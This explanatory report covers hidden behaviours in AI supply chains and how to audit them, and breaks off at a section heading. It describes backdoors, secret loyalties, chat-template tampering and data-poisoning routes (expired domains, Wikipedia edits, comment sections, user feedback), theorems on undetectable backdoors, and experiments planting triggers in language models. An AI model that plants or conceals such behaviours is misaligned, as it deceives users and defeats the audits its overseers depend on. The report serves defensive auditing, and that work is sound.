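# Where hidden behaviours can sit in AI supply chains and how to audit them

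## The parts of an AI system that could carry a hidden behaviour

An AI supply chain is the set of people, companies and components behind a working AI system. One organisation gathers training data, another trains a model on it, volunteers or firms convert and package the model, and other companies sell the software and chips that run it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sorts the parts into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services.

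A hidden behaviour is something a system does, under some conditions, that its users and operators have not been told about and that ordinary tests miss. Any supplier in the chain might introduce one, and its location determines which checks could find it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that AI inherits the weaknesses of ordinary software supply chains and adds other dependencies, such as data collection and models trained by third parties.

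In an invented example, a public agency wants an assistant that summarises letters from citizens, and it prefers to run the model itself. It picks an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns input into output. The full model needs more memory than the agency can pay for, so the agency downloads a smaller copy, published by a volunteer, that stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. It runs this copy on accelerators rented from a cloud company, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, most often graphics processors (GPUs). A caseworker pastes in a letter and gets a summary back.

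### From the answer back to the data

A **chip** did the arithmetic behind each word of that summary, multiplying and adding an enormous number of values. One company designs the GPU, a factory makes it, a server manufacturer mounts it on a board, and the cloud company houses it. Any of them could in principle alter it, and so could someone who handled the board in transit. A chip that returned different results under some condition could change which word the model chose, even if every file in the layers above was intact. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) advises starting with the hardware and working upwards, because each layer relies on the one beneath.

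**Firmware** is low-level software that runs on a chip or board and controls it. Some NVIDIA GPUs contain a small processor that takes over start-up and management tasks, and NVIDIA installs that processor's firmware along with the driver. The Linux kernel documentation's page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a chain of start-up checks on Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs. A security processor boots from read-only memory and checks the firmware of a second controller, which then checks and loads the management firmware. Only firmware with NVIDIA's signature should pass these checks, but a hidden behaviour could still come from NVIDIA, anyone who obtained its signing key, or anyone who found a flaw in the chain. The server board also has firmware from other vendors. Software this close to the hardware could, in principle, interfere with memory or calculations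 without the operating system detecting it.

The **inference code** runs above the firmware. It loads the weights, formats the input, runs the computation and selects the output. The agency might use the open-source program llama.cpp or a ready-made installation from the cloud company. Maintainers, whoever packages the build and whoever administers the server could all change this code. The model only produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the inference code picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Altered code could therefore insert an instruction before the caseworker's letter or replace the model's output.

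The **chat template** is a small program shipped with a model that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Models learn in training to expect certain markers around each speaker's turn, and the template inserts them. The agency downloaded its template in a single GGUF file, which also holds the weights and the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens. Most templates use a language with conditions and loops, so a template can treat a few conversations differently from the rest. Anyone who repackages the file can edit the template without changing the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files, with 3,130 distinct templates among them, on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, in April 2026.

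Then come the **weights**. Developers usually publish them at full precision, as Fogel and colleagues point out, and community members make the smaller copies that people actually run. The process, quantization, stores weights at lower precision so that a model needs less memory. It involves more than rounding. In the notation of Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, the resulting file is

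Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Here T is the conversion and W the full-precision weights. The recipe θ sets how coarsely to store each part. C is calibration data, which consists of statistics from running the model over sample text. These steer the rounding towards preserving the weights that matter most. M covers the tokenizer, the template and other non-weight contents, and E is the machine and software build used for the conversion. The volunteer usually supplies C and M, and often also W, after converting the developer's release into a 16-bit file. An alteration could therefore come from the developer's staff, an intruder who swaps in different weights, someone who trained the model further along the way, or the volunteer. Altered weights change the probabilities for the next token, perhaps only in certain contexts.

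The **training data** is the part furthest back in the supply chain. Data poisoning means adding or altering training records so that the model learns a chosen behaviour. Developers scrape much of the material for pre-training, the first and largest stage, from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider poisoning this material the easier route for an outsider, but an unreliable one, because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, draws mostly on private data, so an attacker generally needs inside access, though user feedback is a partial exception. The agency will probably never see any of these records.

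### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone planted on purpose and that appears when a trigger is present, such as a word, date, context or other condition. NIST's glossary entry for "trojan" adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or users would grow suspicious. For example, the agency's assistant might drop complaints from its summaries whenever a letter names a certain contractor. If no letter in the agency's test set names that contractor, the assistant will pass the test.

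A secret loyalty is a planted tendency to advance one actor's interests without disclosing it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, calls this actor the principal, who might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. If a developer's public rules say that its model should favour some party, the loyalty is not secret, and customers and regulators can object to it. The paper also separates secret loyalties from emergent misalignment, which is bad conduct that arises from training without anyone choosing a beneficiary. Because a secret loyalty has a chosen beneficiary, an auditor can at least list likely principals and test the model for loyalty to each.

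Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two dimensions along which such loyalties vary. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to a model that continuously judges from context whether to act. Action-space breadth ranges from one fixed action to anything the model judges would serve the principal. The assistant that drops complaints about one contractor is narrow on both dimensions. A broad version would read every letter for a chance to help the contractor, and might soften a summary one day and recommend a contract extension the next. Because it would decide from context when to act, no list of trigger phrases would cover its behaviour.

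Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models between these extremes. They trained versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to encourage extreme harmful acts that favour one politician when a user already holds views pointing that way, and to act as ordinary assistants otherwise. They define a narrow secret loyalty as one that makes outputs favouring the principal, here the politician, measurably more likely than in the original model, but only when the activation condition is present. Even when this condition was met, the behaviour appeared only about 70% of the time, so a single well-aimed test could miss it.

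The terms "secret loyalty" and "backdoor" have no settled usage. Banerjee and Aarne reserve "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme for their principal across many situations without a specific trigger, and treat any behaviour that depends on a trigger phrase as a basic backdoor.

### Malware and accidental faults

Some model file formats can run code when a user opens the file, so a malicious file can steal passwords before the model produces any output. This is ordinary malware, and the scanners on model-sharing sites look for it. Fogel and colleagues describe a similar flaw from 2024 in llama-cpp-python, a software library for running models, that let a chat template execute arbitrary code on the host computer. Running templates in a restricted environment fixes that flaw, but it doesn't stop a template from adding a sentence to the model's input, because adding text is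 a template's normal job. In that case, the harm comes through the model's answers. NIST similarly says that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but that finding a poisoned model takes other methods.

Other files are faulty by accident. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 downloadable files in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven were effectively useless. Six of them solved none of 164 programming tasks and the seventh solved six, although higher-precision versions of the same models worked. The broken files ran without crashing and produced wrong text at normal speed.

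A short test exposes a fault that shows in ordinary use, but a backdoored model should do well on the same test. A fault that shows only in rare conditions would also count as a hidden behaviour, but it is a backdoor only if someone planted it. An auditor may not be able to tell from the outputs alone whether someone did.

### Identity checks and behaviour checks

An audit can ask whether a component is the one its supplier named, and it can ask whether that component behaves well.

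Identity checks use a few tools. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. A signature is cryptographic evidence that the holder of a key approved a particular file. Provenance is the record of where a component came from and what people did to it. Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which firmware or software it has loaded. NVIDIA describes attestation as confirming that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". The first two words are fair, but "operating as intended" holds only if it means that the approved firmware loaded. Attestation doesn't show whether a model gives honest summaries.

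Behaviour checks differ mainly in how much access the auditor has. A black-box auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, while a white-box auditor can also inspect the weights and internal computations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to documents, data and deployment details, which lets an auditor scrutinise how the developer built the system. This helps because white-box access typically doesn't include the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. The agency has the weights, so it can attempt a white-box audit, but it can still know nothing about the data used to train them.

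The agency might verify the developer's signature on the full-precision weights, but it runs the volunteer's 4-bit file instead. The volunteer could sign that file, but this would only establish who published it, since a dishonest volunteer can put a valid signature on a tampered copy. A stronger check is to repeat the conversion from the signed weights and compare hashes. This is rarely straightforward. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories and found none that recorded the full build environment.

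Suppose the agency manages the rebuild anyway and every byte matches. This shows that the volunteer followed the stated recipe. But if the developer's weights already contained a backdoor, an honest conversion would produce exactly the same file, and Liu and Tsai summarise what the rebuild offers a verifier in that case as "Nothing". A match also confirms which calibration data the volunteer used, but not whether that data can be trusted. Attestation may show that the rented GPU loaded genuine NVIDIA firmware, but genuine firmware will still run a backdoored model.

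Patodiya's broken files show the same problem without an attacker. Five of the seven were rebuilt from the original weights, and all five matched the rebuilt versions tensor for tensor (a tensor is a block of weights). They were exactly what their recipe should produce, yet they solved no tasks. For one model, adding calibration data without changing the weights or software raised scores at three precision levels from zero to between 76 and 113 of the 164 tasks. In a review of attacks on AI agents, *Agents of Chaos* (2026) credits signatures, hashes, lineage records and attestations with improving transparency, but not with establishing safe behaviour.

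| Part | Possible identity check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Attestation using a key built into the chip | Whether the genuine design has an unwanted function |
| Firmware | Vendor's signature, attestation | Whether the vendor's own firmware has a flaw or a planted function |
| Inference code | Hash or signature of the release | Whether the release contains an undisclosed rule |
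| Chat template | Comparison with the developer's original | Whether the original adds instructions of its own |
| Weights | Hash, signature, rebuild from source | Whether the source weights contain a backdoor |
| Training data | Hashes of downloads, provenance records | Whether the genuine records include poisoned ones |

A failed identity check does not prove tampering, because two conversions of the same model can differ if the software on each machine rounds numbers differently. Behaviour checks still need identity checks to confirm that the file evaluated is the one the agency runs. A favourable safety evaluation of the full-precision model is evidence about a different file. The same is true of an evaluation of last month's download if the volunteer has since replaced it.

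### Why code review does not carry over to weights

A reviewer can read the instructions in inference code and chat templates. The best way to review the agency's template is to compare it with the developer's original and ask what each added condition is for, since a short addition can look like ordinary formatting logic.

Auditors cannot read weights the way they read code. As Banerjee and Aarne explain, programmers write the rules of conventional software explicitly, while a model learns its behaviour from patterns in data. A poisoned training record makes small differences to a great many numbers in the finished model, none of which has a meaning by itself. Comparing versions helps less than it does with code, because quantization changes the stored form of nearly every weight even when nobody has tampered with the model. Some crude tampering is detectable, since setting many weights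 to zero leaves an obvious pattern and adding random noise increases the model's measured error compared with earlier saved versions. A backdoor learned in training doesn't have to produce either effect. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of AI-written software, adds that nobody can check weights entry by entry or roll them back to a clean state. An earlier saved version is a clean state only if someone can show that it predates the poisoning.

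So for weights the auditor depends on tests and on partial methods for interpreting internal computations. There are several kinds of evidence on how well these work. Mathematical theory can establish what an inspector could or could not detect, under stated assumptions. Experiments on one layer at a time, from training data to chips, show whether an alteration can work and how often a given check catches it, but not how often anyone attempts it. Many use planted test models, which researchers have given a known hidden behaviour so they can score detection methods. In blind audits, the auditors don't have that knowledge, which puts them closer to the agency's position. Surveys and incident reports cover systems in real use, but include only what somebody noticed. Trials of verification methods measure whether an outsider can confirm which model or computation actually ran. Risk guidance shows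 what organisations ask of their suppliers, but not whether asking works.

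## What theory says inspection can and cannot prove

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. Anyone who approves a program by reading its source is therefore also trusting the compiler. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson showed how that trust can fail.

### Clean source code, compromised program

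The C compiler is written in C, so programmers use each version to compile the next. Thompson starts with a harmless example, in which they add the code `\v` for a vertical tab. They first have to write the tab's character number, 11, into the compiler's source. Once they have compiled that version, they can replace the number with `\v`, because the new binary supplies the 11 whenever it compiles the compiler's source. The compiler still uses 11 after the number no longer appears in its source.

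A malicious change can persist in the same way. Thompson altered a compiler so that the Unix login program it produced would accept either the user's password or one that Thompson knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have spotted this, so Thompson added a second change that reinserted both whenever the compiler compiled itself. After one build, Thompson could restore the original source and login would stay compromised, "with no trace in source anywhere". According to *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (Schneier, 2006), Thompson tried this on an experimental victim, who noticed nothing even after converting the binaries back into readable instructions, because the compiler had also altered the conversion tool.

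Thompson concluded that no amount of source checking protects a user from untrusted code, and that the problem gets worse at lower levels such as a processor's built-in microcode. An AI system's inference code also goes through compilers, so a clean review of its source cannot prove what the installed program does.

For two decades, security specialists generally thought the attack had no defence. Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposed one that uses a second, unrelated compiler. The auditor compiles the suspect compiler's published source with the second compiler. This should produce a working version of the suspect compiler, although its bytes will differ from the suspect binary's because the second compiler generates different machine code. The auditor then compiles the same source with this new version. The output should match the suspect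 binary byte for byte, because the new version follows the translation rules in the published source. If the suspect compiler contains a self-copying change that its source lacks, the two files will differ.

Diverse double-compiling works only if the second compiler doesn't contain the same planted change, and if compiling the same source twice gives the same bytes. A match also shows only that the binary corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a mailing-list exchange about Wheeler's later dissertation, Evron (2009) objected that the chain of trust continues beyond the compiler until the auditor takes something on faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" can include other components. That widens the test, but the auditor still has to trust whatever does the comparing.

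Wheeler's method is valuable because people can read source code. For a model's weights, the closest equivalent is the data, program and random numbers used in training, and nobody can work out from reading those how the finished model will behave.

### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some models, an auditor who examines the weights directly cannot always find a backdoor, however skilled they are, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers think.

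In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can work out a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that turns a refusal into an approval. It could then sell this service to applicants. The model would still pass the bank's accuracy tests, because ordinary applications almost never contain the change.

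The definition of "undetectable" compares two training procedures. The honest one produces a model *h*, and the dishonest one produces a backdoored model *h′* together with the key. Let *A* be any inspection program that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every *A* that runs in a feasible (polynomial) amount of time,

|Pr[A(h′) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

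Here *n* is the security parameter, which sets how hard the key is to break, and the right-hand side shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*. The inspector therefore raises the alarm almost equally often for clean and backdoored models. For example, an inspector who flags every model catches every backdoor but also rejects every clean model.

Black-box undetectability has to hold only against programs *A* that can query the model but not look inside it, while white-box undetectability has to hold even when *A* receives the complete model and, in the 2022 theorems, the training data.

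The black-box theorem applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography already depends on them. The dishonest trainer adds a check for a valid digital signature hidden in the input, and the check overrides the model's output when it finds one. Nobody can feasibly produce such an input without the signing key. An auditor who opens the model might well notice the added check, but still couldn't find an input that triggers it. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that further training does not reliably remove such a backdoor.

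The white-box theorems apply to more specific models. One covers random Fourier features, a method in which a small network's first layer is made of random numbers and only its final layer learns from data. The proof compares two clouds of random points, an ordinary round one and one bunched into thin parallel sheets along a secret direction. The dishonest trainer draws the first layer from the second cloud and otherwise follows the honest procedure exactly. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) explains that someone who knows the direction can see the sheets. For anyone else, telling the clouds apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. New encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers rely on the same kind of problem.

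The other 2022 white-box theorem covers small networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs. It assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, which roughly means spotting a faint pattern that affects only a few of many measurements.

Three later papers prove white-box results for other models: *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026).

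| Result | Models covered | Inspector's access | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Queries only | Reversing one-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Full model and training data | Lattice problems |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | One hidden layer of random ReLU features | Full model and training data | Sparse PCA |
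| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Models whose honest version also ends with an obfuscation step | Full model | Seeing through cryptographic obfuscation |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep feedforward networks with a fixed random first layer and two further restrictions | Full model | Nothing for detection; lattice problems to stop outsiders using the backdoor |
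| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers with random noise added to some weights | Full model | Sparse PCA |

The result from Bogdanov and colleagues is unusual because it holds even for an inspector with unlimited computing power. Clean and backdoored models have almost the same statistical distribution, so the inspector has only a small advantage in telling them apart, which shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more. The result also assumes that inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range and that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much.

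### Why many real backdoors may still be detectable

These theorems show that someone with the right expertise could build an undetectable backdoor in a certain kind of model, but not that every backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect backdoors made by data poisoning to be detectable, because existing statistical methods pick up the traces that poisoned records leave. Experiments are needed to measure how often a method catches a real planted behaviour.

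None of the white-box theorems covers a large language model that a developer trains and releases in the ordinary way. The obfuscation result extends to language models only if the honest developer also scrambles the finished model with a cryptographic tool, a step that Bogdanov and colleagues describe as far from practical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) mentions another construction for language models in which no feasible search finds an input that triggers the backdoor, even with access to the weights. This is weaker than white-box undetectability, because an auditor might still be able to tell that the model has a backdoor.

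An undetectable backdoor may also be of little use to its owner. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the Fourier-feature construction, someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs that work better than the owner's. Their own backdoor does give its owner an advantage, but a narrower one than the power to choose any output. It lets the owner find pairs of different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same.

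The definition also assumes that the inspector has no trusted copy of the model to compare it with. If a developer has already published the weights, comparing hashes would reveal that a volunteer had altered them, however well hidden the backdoor, unless the model had also been quantized, which changes the hash anyway.

The Fourier-feature theorem gives auditors reason to check the random numbers used in training as well, because a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering with them alone. A customer could supply the data, specify the program and obtain proof that the trainer ran it correctly, and still receive a backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove they came from a fair source, or several servers could generate them jointly. Such proofs take the trainer considerably more computation than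 the training itself. They also suit only a supplier who provides just computing power, whereas most model developers are also paid to decide how to train the model.

The white-box results can be at least partly put into practice. Collins and colleagues implemented the core of the Fourier-feature backdoor with ordinary scientific software, and their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between clean and backdoored models. They did not attempt to reproduce the lattice argument, and a finite set of tests can't confirm that a backdoor is undetectable to every feasible inspector. But their work makes it harder to argue that only specialists in cryptographic software could build such a backdoor.

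Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. That is sound advice about whom to trust, but inspection is still worth doing because it may catch the cruder backdoors that a less capable attacker would plant. For ordinary language models, no one has yet proved either that a careful backdoor can escape every inspector or that some inspector would find it.

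### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail, a defender might try to neutralise any hidden behaviour without first finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The simplest example is a program that adds numbers (modulo some *n*) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it again to add the two results. This takes three calls, so the chance that at least one goes wrong is at most 45%. Because that is below half, the user can make an error very unlikely by repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the majority answer, without ever learning which inputs were faulty.

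Mitigation for machine-learning models has two versions. Global mitigation produces a whole clean model. It requires some correctly labelled examples, and the true answers must lie close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. Local mitigation cleans one answer at a time and requires the true answers to lie close to a linear or polynomial function. In the basic linear version, the defender queries the model at random points on a line through the input of interest, extrapolates to that input, and takes the median over several lines. The potential error grows with the number of input variables, although the number of queries does not, so the original model has to be much more accurate than the answer the defender wants.

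Both versions treat the model as a black box that may be malicious in any way, as long as it is accurate on average. A defender can check average accuracy with a modest random sample. The assumption about the true answers is much harder to satisfy. It must hold for the task itself, along with conditions on how inputs are distributed, and nobody has shown that a good summary of a citizen's letter is even approximately a linear function of its words. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that such methods might one day work on real models.

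The 2022 paper had already proposed a simpler treatment: averaging the model's answers over small random changes to the input. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the attacker's trigger makes. An attacker who knows the size of the random changes can design a trigger that still works despite them.

### When a defender can spot a trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who watches a model in use and must decide whether one particular input is setting off a backdoor. They set this up as a game:

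1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks a clean function *f* from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must tell which.

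The defender can inspect the function fully. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(ε × VC))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function matching every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender wins almost every time only when ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

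The defence behind this formula trains a replacement on a small batch of the suspect function's answers. The batch has to be large compared with VC so that the replacement learns enough, and small compared with 1/ε so that the batch probably includes no altered answers. If both are possible, the defender trains many replacements and runs them on the suspicious input. If most disagree with the suspect function's answer, that suggests a trigger. Rarer backdoors are easier to defend against this way, because they are less likely to contaminate the batch.

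In general this defence takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for any class that a program can learn quickly from examples. They also show that no fast defence covers all circuits of reasonable size, if one-way functions exist and a strong form of program obfuscation is possible. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no fast defence can work for every network either. Decision trees are easier to defend when inputs are uniformly random. The defender can run the tree once and count the questions on the path to its answer, since an unusually long path suggests a trigger.

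The positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues say that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor. Someone who wants to hide complaints about one contractor has chosen the trigger, so the guarantee doesn't cover that case. In the 2024 work on removal, by contrast, the attacker may choose the input but has no control over the task.

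### How many random tests are enough

Auditors who can't rely on any of these guarantees often fall back on testing. Suppose a behaviour appears on a fraction *p* of inputs. One random test misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, the probabilities multiply, so the chance that *n* tests all miss it is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If each test independently has probability *p* of a hit, the chance of no hits in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, the auditor needs this to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/*p* tests when *p* is small.

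If a behaviour appears on one input in a million and an auditor runs 100,000 random tests, *pn* is 0.1 and the chance of missing the behaviour every time is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. The auditor would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of catching it.

Suppose that faulty or malicious software alters 0.1% of a system's outputs, and the auditor compares randomly chosen outputs with trustworthy recalculations. The auditor needs about 3,000 checks (3/*p*) for a 95% chance of catching at least one alteration, which many organisations can manage. If a check detects an altered output only half the time, the auditor needs about 6,000.

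After 3,000 clean checks, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate of tampering is below about 0.1%. In a system that summarises 100,000 letters a day, that still allows nearly 100 altered summaries daily. The checks also have to be unpredictable, because an attacker who knows which outputs the auditor will examine can leave those alone.

A deliberately chosen trigger is harder to find than the formula suggests, because *p* is the behaviour's frequency among the auditor's tests, and the attacker can make that frequency almost zero. The backdoor that responds to one contractor's name has a *p* of exactly zero if no test letter contains that name, however many letters the auditor tests. The same applies to a trigger date that hasn't arrived yet. A trigger made of five words in order, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 10,000, could be any of 10^20 phrases, so an auditor testing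 random five-word phrases would need about 3 × 10^20 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it.

Rarity also limits the damage from an accidental fault, because a fault that affects one input in a million will affect about one user request in a million. It may not limit the damage from a backdoor, because an attacker who knows the trigger can send it whenever it would be useful, or can choose as the trigger a name that is missing from the tests but common in the letters that matter.

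Auditors can improve their chances by choosing inputs instead of drawing them at random. If a behaviour appears 70% of the time under the right condition, as in Lamerton and Roger's politically loyal models, five independent tests under that condition have about a 0.2% chance (0.3^5) of all missing it. A good guess about the condition can therefore be more useful than millions of random tests, but guessing will not produce a valid cryptographic signature if the behaviour requires one.

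## Experiments on training data

Most of what auditors know about data poisoning comes from experiments in which researchers add poisoned records to a training set, train a model on it and test whether the planted behaviour appears. These experiments show how much poisoned data it takes to plant the behaviour, but a real attacker would also have to get that data into a developer's training set.

### How poisoned records could get in

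An outsider can poison training data through the public web. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer who uses one downloads the pages afresh. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) pointed out that whoever controls an address can change the page after the list is published, and that attackers already buy expired domains for other purposes. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image dataset, in this way costs about $60.

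Attackers can poison training data through Wikipedia because developers train on periodic snapshots, which can preserve a malicious edit even if volunteers soon remove it. An earlier estimate found that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Using that figure, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that Wikipedia edits alone could poison up to 0.27% of the training data for OLMo, an open model. Outsiders can also contribute to public code repositories, and Banerjee and Aarne cite an alleged poisoning of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 through such repositories.

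Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text an outsider could plant through comment sections. They checked 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most pre-training text, and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in archived copies, so nothing went onto a live site, and ran the pages through the text extraction and filters of Dolma 3, an open training set. The planted text survived extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the surviving pages passed the filters:

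0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13% of crawled pages

For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The 0.13% figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, since reaching it would require someone to post on every page with a comment section and no site to block automated comments. Other developers also filter their data differently. The same method ruled out online advertisements as a route, because their text never appears in the extracted pages.

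Post-training data is harder to reach because most of it is private. Some of it comes from outside firms that employ people to write or grade answers, so an attacker would need access to one of these firms or to the developer. Banerjee and Aarne think such an attack may succeed more often than one through the web, because an insider can read the filtering code and write records that pass it. They also think developers probably vet this data less strictly, and they call for research into ways a contractor could prove that nobody has tampered with its data.

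User feedback is an exception, because some developers train on ordinary users' votes on answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote in *LLM Hypnosis*. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on this feedback made it state invented facts and write less secure code, while its general test scores hardly changed. However, in the tests with invented facts, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. One account on a popular service would normally contribute a far smaller share, and a developer could cap that share.

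Developers also train on text that other models have written. An outsider could publish a poisoned synthetic dataset and hope that developers download it. To poison the data that a developer generates itself, an attacker would need inside access to tamper with the model that generates it, unless that model already carried a hidden behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty on to its successors through the text it produces.

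### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to describe poison mainly as a share. This made large models look fairly safe, because 0.1% of a 100-trillion-token corpus is 100 billion tokens, more than most attackers could plant.

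The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, which came to about 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice the standard amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

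The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary prompts with and without the trigger and compared the outputs' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

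The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in two smaller sets of tests. In one, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples were needed.

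These results cover models of up to 13 billion parameters, and leading models are far larger. The team put the documents directly into the training data, so the experiment did not test filters. They also did not check whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic post-training, or whether 250 documents would be enough to plant a more complicated behaviour, such as an AI agent taking a harmful action in a particular context.

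*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that last point. Hu and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They used poisoned documents to train the models to run a harmful command when a trigger appeared. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in Souly and colleagues' experiment, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. This figure comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues measured it after post-training, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. But it suggests that 250 documents, while perhaps enough to make a model produce gibberish, may be far too few for behaviour more useful to an attacker.

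The number of poisoned records doesn't always matter more than their share of the dataset. In fine-tuning experiments with a subtler kind of poison, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that 2,000 poisoned records among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

### Whether the behaviour survives later training

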